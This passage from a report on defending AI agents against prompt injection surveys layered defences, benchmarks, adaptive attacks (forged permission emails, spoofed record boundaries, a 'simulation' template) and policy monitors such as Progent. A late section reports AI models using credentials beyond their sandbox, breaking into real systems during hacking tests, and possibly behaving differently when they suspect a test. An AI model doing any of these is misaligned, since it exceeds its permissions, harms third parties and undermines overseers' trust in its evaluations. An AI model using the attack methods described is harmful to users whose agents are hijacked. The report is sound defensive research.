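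Even a small overlap in what the layers miss matters. Suppose there are three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they failed independently, together they would miss 0.1%. But if 2% of attacks are of a new kind that no layer detects, and the layers fail independently on the rest, together they miss just over 2%, about twenty times as many. A fourth layer that also missed the new kind would hardly help.

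Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check on real layers, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring both approvals would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands getting through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their failures had been independent, the share would have fallen to 9.5%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, where a second layer was most needed.

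Even three independent layers may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 1%, the defender could use five independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts, which would reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 100,000. Or the defender could keep the three layers and stop the attacker after ten attempts.

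Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same email 1,000 times may achieve little more than sending it once, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the formula suggests. Suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked an email and can reuse whatever got past the earlier ones. Getting past each of the three layers then takes about ten attempts, or 30 in total, whereas blind guessing would take 1,000 on average.

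### What has to hold for layering to work

The layers need to fail for different reasons. A filter and a model trained on the same known attacks are likely to miss the same new ones. Attackers can also combine techniques. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* gives the example of an injection that arrives in a planted document, is disguised with unusual characters and uses a tool with excessive access.

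One way to reduce the overlap is to prevent one layer from reading the attacker's text. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google does this. The browser's main model reads web pages and proposes actions, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. The critic sees only metadata about each action, not unfiltered web content, so a hostile page cannot inject instructions into it directly.

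But the critic also has less context. In the earlier example of a roofer's invoice with a fraudster's account number, the user asked the agent to pay the roofer, so the critic might well approve the payment. The Abdelnabi–Bagdasarian theorem also applies to a stack of layers. Layers that all rely on the same evidence cannot detect a perfect forgery, however many there are. Detecting it requires a layer with different evidence, such as a check of the partner's accounting system.

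Attempts also need to be limited, which is where monitoring comes in. David C advises organisations to log tool calls and respond to failed ones, because an attacker will probably have to hone an attack before it works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads the defender to shut the attacker out with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

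*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*).

With *p* = 0.1% and *d* = 5%, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 2%, however many attempts they make. Without monitoring, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Claude Code has a simple limit of this type, which makes it go back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The formula assumes that the defender can keep out an attacker who has been detected, but a stranger who sends email can open another account. An attacker who has practised on a private copy of the agent may also need only one attempt against the real target, which leaves no earlier failures to detect.

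Finally, some layers must not depend on a model's judgement. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) proposes a reference monitor, called a policy engine, which might, for example, block any purchase above $500 and require confirmation for those between $100 and $500.

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to write for a large range of actions. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wants, or it may be a leak, and a simple rule cannot separate the two cases. They use models for the cases that need context and rules for the hard limits, and argue that neither is enough alone. Where context matters, though, the assistant still relies on a model that an attacker can fool.

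User confirmation is hard to classify here because software can reliably display the request, but the protection depends on the user reading it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The difference suggests that users look harder at occasional, substantial decisions, though it does not prove that they are careless with individual requests, most of which were probably harmless. An assistant that asks only before paying a new supplier may therefore get more careful answers than one that asks before every action.

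### Who relies on layers

The British and corporate advocates of layered controls mostly accept that there is no general guarantee against prompt injection. David C of the NCSC recommends marking untrusted text to make attacks harder. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and against products whose makers claim to "stop" injection. He emphasises safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

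He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the mail assistant would lose access to the user's accounts as soon as it read a stranger's email. Removing standing access is a redesign, so his advice goes beyond adding layers.

Google takes a similar view of guarantees. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The company searches for new attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its defences. Ordinary rules are useful partly because engineers can change a setting faster than they can retrain a model. In August 2026, Google's Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong argued that building autonomous agents "does not require accepting unconstrained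 risk" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*). They want the infrastructure around the model to enforce strict limits.

OpenAI does not expect a complete solution either, and tries to find attacks before criminals do. The model that discovered the resignation-letter injection tests its attacks on a simulation of the browser agent. It receives a full record of the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and uses it to revise each attempt. For injections that still get through, OpenAI uses Safe Url, a mechanism designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either asks the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

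Microsoft (2025) calls indirect injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models and does not rely on blocking every attempt. It compares its approach to how programmers handle memory errors in ordinary software, where they assume some bugs will survive and add protections to stop attackers from exploiting them. Petri's *Microsoft Introduces AI Containment Strategies for Secure Enterprise Adoption* describes similar, more recent guidance, which includes limits on agents' access, better monitoring and a way to shut agents down quickly.

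Anthropic's standard is that auto mode should be at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests. It says the classifier "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to systems that serve real customers. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

All four companies sell agents and benefit if customers consider the remaining risk acceptable. Their products combine layers of both kinds:

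| Product | Layers that rely on a model | Limits in ordinary code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Training on known attacks, a classifier that scans pages, the User Alignment Critic | Links written by the model can lead only to known public addresses; the agent needs confirmation to visit listed banking and medical sites | Parker |
| ChatGPT | Training on attacks found in simulation | Optional Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests | OpenAI, Willison |
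| Claude Code in auto mode | Scans of tool results, a classifier that reviews tool calls | The user's own permission rules; a return to manual approval after repeated blocks | Anthropic |
| Copilot | Marking of untrusted text, a classifier that looks for injections | File permissions; blocks on known routes for leaking data; in Outlook, only the user can send a draft | Microsoft |

### What the two camps still dispute

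At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The companies would probably agree. The remaining dispute is about what this means for agents in use today.

People disagree about how far to trust layers that are themselves models. Willison is unconvinced by AI-based protections against injection and prefers a sandbox whose limits on files and network connections do not depend on a model. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts in a commissioned test succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but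 Willison wants more independent confirmation. Later in August, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had bypassed auto mode, and that in a few runs the classifier had blocked Claude's attempt to stop the malicious program.

The camps also draw different conclusions from failed attacks. In a public challenge in 2026, people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant without extracting its secret. Willison takes this as a sign that training has made injection much harder, but not as a guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The arithmetic supports his caution. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 0.05%. If the rate were 0.05%, there would still be a 39% chance that at least one of 1,000 further attempts succeeded. The result also covers only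 the methods that people tried.

A third dispute is over default settings. When OpenAI released Lockdown Mode in June 2026, Willison welcomed it because its limits do not depend on AI, but he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that the mode reduces functionality and that he recommends it to people whose identity or work puts them at higher risk, implying that most people do not need it. This position is coherent if ordinary users attract few skilled attackers, but it is weaker if one email can work against many users, because an attacker then does not have to single anyone out.

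The most practical disagreement may be over which tasks agents should not be given. Syed and colleagues would match safeguards to the consequences of failure, and they class financial account management as high-risk and scheduling as moderate. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, proposes that finance teams have Chrome's agent log into several billing platforms, then retrieve and reconcile the invoices. Chrome requires a person to approve any payment. Google considers this task suitable for a layered defence. An organisation following David C's advice would first ask whether it could tolerate the agent misreading a forged invoice and the person approving the payment because they relied on the agent's summary.

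The camps disagree less about engineering than these arguments suggest. Chrome's critic draws partly on CaMeL, one of the research redesigns, and Google also plans to restrict the agent to websites relevant to its current task. A component that does not read untrusted web content would decide which sites qualify, and the agent could read some of them but not click or type there. The first version enforces only part of this, because it does not keep a separate list of read-only sites. The complete version would remove much of the agent's standing access, so it would rely on redesign as well as layers.

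## Experiments on training the model and filtering what it reads

The products in the last section all rely partly on a model that resists injections, a filter that spots them, or both. Developers can improve either without changing the agent's core design. Experiments since 2024 have measured how much protection these improvements give, and the results depend heavily on who writes the attacks and when.

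### How researchers measure attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test environment of the same name. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Every user task is paired with every injection task in the same setting. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 test cases, and the four settings together have 629.

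In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will read while doing the user's task, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks in the simulated accounts whether, for instance, the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

These checks measure attack success rate and utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. The two need to be read together, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but also a utility of 0%. AgentDojo also reports utility under attack, because an injection can ruin the user's task without achieving what the attacker wanted.

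In 2024, the models tested on AgentDojo solved fewer than 66% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a separate detector cut the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models were easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). AgentDojo also runs each injection task as an ordinary user request to show whether the agent could carry it out.

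AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence under test. An adaptive attack is developed against a particular defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many developers still tested their defences only against fixed attacks.

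### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading a defence's reported results can be. The researchers attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the twelve were mainly for jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to make a model misbehave. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had little commercial reason to want this result.

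Their automated attacks all repeat a loop in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to working, keeps the best and revises them. In one version a language model suggests the revisions, and in another the researchers also train that model to write better attacks. They separately ran an online competition with over 500 people.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
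|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers show the model which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The program repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A classifier scans for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier scans for injections | 71% |
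| MELON | A second run with a different request checks whether the same tool calls appear | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Much of the difference comes from how the successful texts were worded. One text used against Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did not help. Texts that got past the classifiers often looked like routine office policy, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine office policy.

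Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks advantages that a stranger emailing someone's assistant would not have. The attacks could use a great deal of computing power, and those against classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each try. The human attackers often had little information but still beat every defence they tried. On a subset of the scenarios, the humans collectively succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%. A scenario counted as broken by the humans if any one of hundreds of people broke it, so the experiment is strong evidence that successful attacks existed but little help in estimating how often an ordinary criminal would find one.

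Instruction hierarchies, in which a model learns to rank the developer's and user's instructions above text from tools, did badly even without adaptive attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete success. They also cite a detector, Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark, and all of them after a trivial adaptation. Narisetty and colleagues work for a security company, LaunchSafe, and argue for enforcement outside the model, so they have a reason to stress such failures.

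### A public competition

These defences were mostly additions to older models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a larger competition, which tested the defences developers had since trained into the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000, making about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

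In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. To win, the participant has to make the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it left the user no obvious clue.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of all attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper and nobody from Google did, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

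A success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

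Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally succeeded on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to reach many people's agents might therefore do best to develop attacks on the most robust model available. One template telling the model it was inside a simulation worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

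The participants had more information than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call to aim for. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that people often switch on. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the risk in real use.

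### One attempt and a hundred

Results for Opus 4.5 also show how repeated attempts help attackers. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures from Gray Swan's adaptive tests of the model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula for repeated attempts would give about 38% for ten, which is slightly too high, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

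The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were more vulnerable than others. Suppose the attacker had a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. This would produce success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Anthropic published. Three success rates are too few to establish that the model was immune in the other 37%, and a different attacker might have succeeded in some of those too. But the pattern fits a model with reliable defences in some situations and a weakness in others that repeated attempts will find. An average success rate doesn't show owners which kind of situation their own agent is in.

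Anthropic's later figures support the same conclusion. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared two sets of results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%. The model's apparent security therefore depended heavily on what it was connected to.

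Models released since then are much more robust. Anthropic's system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that single attacks succeeded 0.43% of the time when the model was operating a computer. On a general test of indirect injection, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and about 5% or 6% with a hundred. The next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed the card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Testers made 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test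 it includes.

VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers, so the best comparisons for GPT and Gemini models come from outsiders. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 fixed injections succeeded against GPT-5.2. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

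Training has clearly worked against text that tells an agent to do something other than its task. The next two experiments used other kinds of attacks, and one included GPT-5.2 in both its ordinary and new tests.

### Emails that claim permission

In the experiments behind their theorem, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested attacks that make an action look authorised. They began with 4,200 pairs of business emails to a user with an email assistant. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which either claimed some authority (for example, that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements) or just mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. None of the emails contained the phrases that filters usually look for.

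Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, could tell the emails apart. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen suspicious email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test is slightly unfair, because Meta did not train them to recognise false claims of authority. But the gains from better training could only be limited, since whether the assistant should reply depends on what the user asked for, and a filter that reads only the email lacks this information.

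The researchers also tested SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have sent a reply. After emails that claimed authority, the original model replied 54.0% of the time and SecAlign replied 88.2% of the time. When the researchers asked both models to flag suspicious content in ordinary injection emails, the original flagged 89.8% and SecAlign flagged 54.6%, although neither obeyed the injections. These results show that a model can get better at ignoring injections while getting worse at judging what its user has permitted, but a test of one training method on one model does not show that resistance training generally backfires.

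For the main attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both attacker and target. The attacking copy could read the assistant's standing instructions. It wrote an email, received feedback on why the assistant had or had not replied, and tried again, up to 15 times in each of three runs per scenario. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with one of 150 (0.67%) for the original emails. The attacker's first email succeeded 61.4% of the time.

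Most often, the attacker invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email. In its written reasoning, the assistant identified the original version of one email as a prompt injection. After the rewrite, it treated the permission as something the user had "explicitly stated", although only the email claimed this.

The best of these emails also worked, unchanged, on other companies' models. They succeeded 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. Each success produced only an unauthorised reply, and a model might resist more often if the email asked for a payment. Still, the emails succeeded far more often against GPT-5.2 than AgentDojo's fixed injections, which worked on it only 0.2% of the time.

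Agents make some mistakes even without an attacker, and users can prevent many of them with a simple instruction. In a further test, a colleague's email requested both an internal job that the user had delegated, such as creating a ticket, and a message to someone outside the company, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that external messages needed their sign-off, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

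Seeing the user's habits first helped the agents less reliably. In 300 other scenarios, the agents received one request outside their remit, either immediately or after a series of legitimate ones. The legitimate history reduced the share of improper requests that Sonnet 4.6 carried out from 29.9% to 7.0%, but GPT-5.4's share fell only from 36.2% to 24.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 32.2% to 24.2%.

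Writing down a boundary is therefore well worth the effort, at least for the latest models. But nobody in the boundary test was trying to deceive the agent. A rule that external messages need the user's sign-off gives an attacker a reason to forge one, and forged permission worked best in the main attack.

### Forged records

Choi and colleagues found another way to bypass training that teaches a model to separate instructions from data. An agent's data includes facts it has good reason to trust, such as the sender's address that the mail service attaches to a message, and text that anyone can write, such as the message itself. In agent data injection, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for the trusted part. For example, an attacker can format the body of one email to resemble the end of that email and the start of another, apparently from a colleague. The model may then read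 it as two messages, even though the mail program correctly treats it as one.

Programmers have dealt with similar tricks in databases, where an attacker has to exactly reproduce the punctuation that separates fields. Choi and colleagues found that with language models, even the wrong punctuation often worked, including punctuation that the mail program had already neutralised. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged entries in a common data format succeeded between 31% and 43% of the time.

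They then added 108 attacks of this type to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2. The success rate was 49.1%, compared with the 0.2% for ordinary injections. Filters barely changed this:

| Defence | What happened to the forged records |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% succeeded |
| Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text | 50.0% succeeded, and the classifier detected none of the 108 |
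| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% succeeded |
| Random labels on genuine fields, which an attacker cannot guess | 28.7% succeeded |

AlignmentCheck checks whether the agent is still doing the user's task, and an agent given forged data usually is. It flagged 14 of the attacks for human review but identified the real reason in only one, so a person reading its explanations would have looked in the wrong place for the other 13. The random labels are a control that can be added to an existing agent, and they reduced utility only slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. Only a strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but it requires a redesign, and the agent then completed only 36.5% of its tasks.

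The technique also worked on three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three accepted a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer. They also approved and merged malicious code after reading a record of a review that had never happened. They asked the user for confirmation first, but the explanation they gave relied on the same forged record. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws before publication, and the three companies acknowledged them.

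This failure differs from the forged approval in the theorem, where the agent cannot tell whether the approval is genuine. Here the real sender's address is in the prompt, so a model that read the format correctly would not be fooled. Training could in principle fix this, but apparently nobody had tried it on these models.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Even without being misled by other people's text, an agent can decide to use access that nobody gave it, usually because this helps it finish a task. Anthropic tests for this by putting a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and watching whether it uses credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.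 *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

The behaviour also occurs outside artificial sandboxes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, on a simulated network with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other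 case as serious. All of these were hacking exercises, which encourage a model to break into things, so they are weak evidence of how often an email assistant would overstep.

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, but the 3.1% is too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

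A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows how much this could matter. If Mythos 5.2 was equally suspicious in the sandbox scenarios and never overstepped when it was suspicious, then all the violations came from the remaining 4% of scenarios, and the model overstepped in about 78% of those (3.1 ÷ 4). There is no evidence that suspicion has such a strong effect, and a model can consider that something might be a test without believing that it is. The true rate in ordinary use could well be close to 3.1%, but the test alone cannot rule out a rate many times higher.

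A model that suspects it is in a simulation could also attack more often, because it has less reason to be careful. The four break-ins may be examples. AISI checked this for its own incident by replaying the scenario and telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026), so a mistaken belief in a simulation does not seem to be the main explanation, at least for that model.

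Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Comparing a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in everyday work, where it has no particular reason to suspect a test, would provide better evidence.

### What better models can settle

A better model would help if the agent already had the information it needed. An agent that obeys a stranger's plain command can see that the user asked for something else. One that misreads a forged record can see the true sender, and one that takes credentials from outside its sandbox usually has some indication of the limits of its permission. Developers can train against all of these failures, and the figures for plain commands and sandboxes have already fallen by a factor of ten or more.

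A more perceptive model will notice clumsily forged approvals, and it can learn to treat a quotation in an email as the sender's claim about the user. But when the forgery is good, deciding whether to act on that claim still involves the trade-off in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, and training can only change how cautious the model is there.

Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in experiments never proves it robust. GPT-5.2 would have looked almost perfectly secure if tested only on AgentDojo's standard injections, but two research teams found weaknesses by changing the kind of deception. The newest Claude models may have no comparable weakness, or they may have one that nobody has published yet.

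The owner of a mail assistant that still uses a model from 2025 could probably prevent more attacks by replacing the model than by adding another filter. But the new model's success rate is an estimate based on the attacks and settings that testers tried. If a single forged approval could empty an account, the owner needs a payment limit that holds even when the model is wrong.

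## Experiments on checking actions outside the model

Something outside the model has to enforce a payment limit for it to hold when the model is wrong. The usual way to add such a limit to an existing agent is a reference monitor, which checks tool calls as they leave the agent. Researchers have built several since 2025, and in their own tests some cut the attack success rate to 1% or less. The monitors differed much more in how much useful work the agents could still do.

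### One tool call through a monitor

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of the same name that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, and can set conditions on the call's arguments, which are the values the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to read her unread mail and send a summary to her business partner, Tom, whose address she gives. One of the emails contains an injection, and the assistant tries to send a contract to the stranger who wrote it. Progent handles the call as follows:

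1. The call reaches Progent before it reaches the mail tool.
2. Progent looks up the rules for the tool that sends email. If it found none, it would block the call by default.
3. It compares the call's arguments with the rules, starting with any that forbid calls. The only relevant rule allows an email if the recipient is Tom's address. This recipient is the stranger, so the rule does not apply.
4. Progent blocks the call and returns an error, which gives the reason and repeats the user's task. The assistant can carry on and send the summary to Tom.

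No model takes part in these steps, so the wording of the hostile email doesn't affect the outcome. The rule is also much narrower than a typical token scope.

Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code. People who use a finished product can run Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code. They change the addresses the agent uses for its model and MCP tools so that this traffic passes through Progent. The proxy cannot check the agent's built-in tools, while the Codex sandbox has the opposite gap. An agent that could read the mail token and run its own commands might bypass the proxy and contact the mail service directly, so the token is safest behind the monitor, where the agent cannot read it.

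### Rules that a model writes

The rule about Tom makes sense only for this request, and the user is unlikely to write it herself. Progent has a language model write the first policy from her request and the list of tools. The model has not yet seen any mail, so a stranger cannot influence it.

Some tasks turn out to need more permissions. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it has to post a message on Slack. The policy-writing model then proposes an update, but by now it has read outside text that could mislead it. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can prove logical statements. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

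A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Anything else needs approval, either from a person or from a setting the owner chose earlier.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate depended on how they handled updates:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 39.9% |
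| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Every update approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every added permission | 0% |

The main result was an attack success rate of 1.0%, with utility about the same. Shi and colleagues approved every update in that test to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check prevented nothing. The result therefore depended on the policy-writing model not being fooled. Three adaptive attacks on that model raised the success rate only slightly.

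With the first policy alone, injected text could not affect the rules, so the attacks in the remaining 2.5% of cases must have used calls that the user's request seemed to justify. The 0% result depends on a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone. Anthropic's experiment on approval requests suggests that many real reviewers would do worse. But they would have little to read, since only 6% of the updates added permissions.

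### LaunchSafe's reproduction

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test at LaunchSafe. LaunchSafe bases its own security tools on enforcement outside the model, so it benefits from a good result. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs.

Narisetty and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a routine step with prior approval, to try to get the policy writer to permit it. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They suspect that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack.

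With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about fifteen times as many model calls. Utility did not change on the banking tasks, but it fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on the Slack tasks. In the office setting, it fell from 56.3% to 28.5% with no measured benefit, because no attack had succeeded there even without Progent.

The study covered only eight user tasks in each of three settings, with one weak model and one family of handwritten attacks. It did not include the kind of automated search that broke most of the filters in the last section, or an attack that used only actions the policy already allowed. The weak model may also explain much of the lost utility. *APEX* (2026), which introduces a rival monitor, reports a test of Progent on AgentDojo with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attack success fell from 17.0% to 0.6%, and utility under attack rose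 from 73.8% to 77.7%.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo is a favourable test for a monitor like Progent because most of its tasks are predictable. A request to pay a particular bill contains almost all the information the policy writer needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

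AgentDyn is an alternative benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools to choose from.

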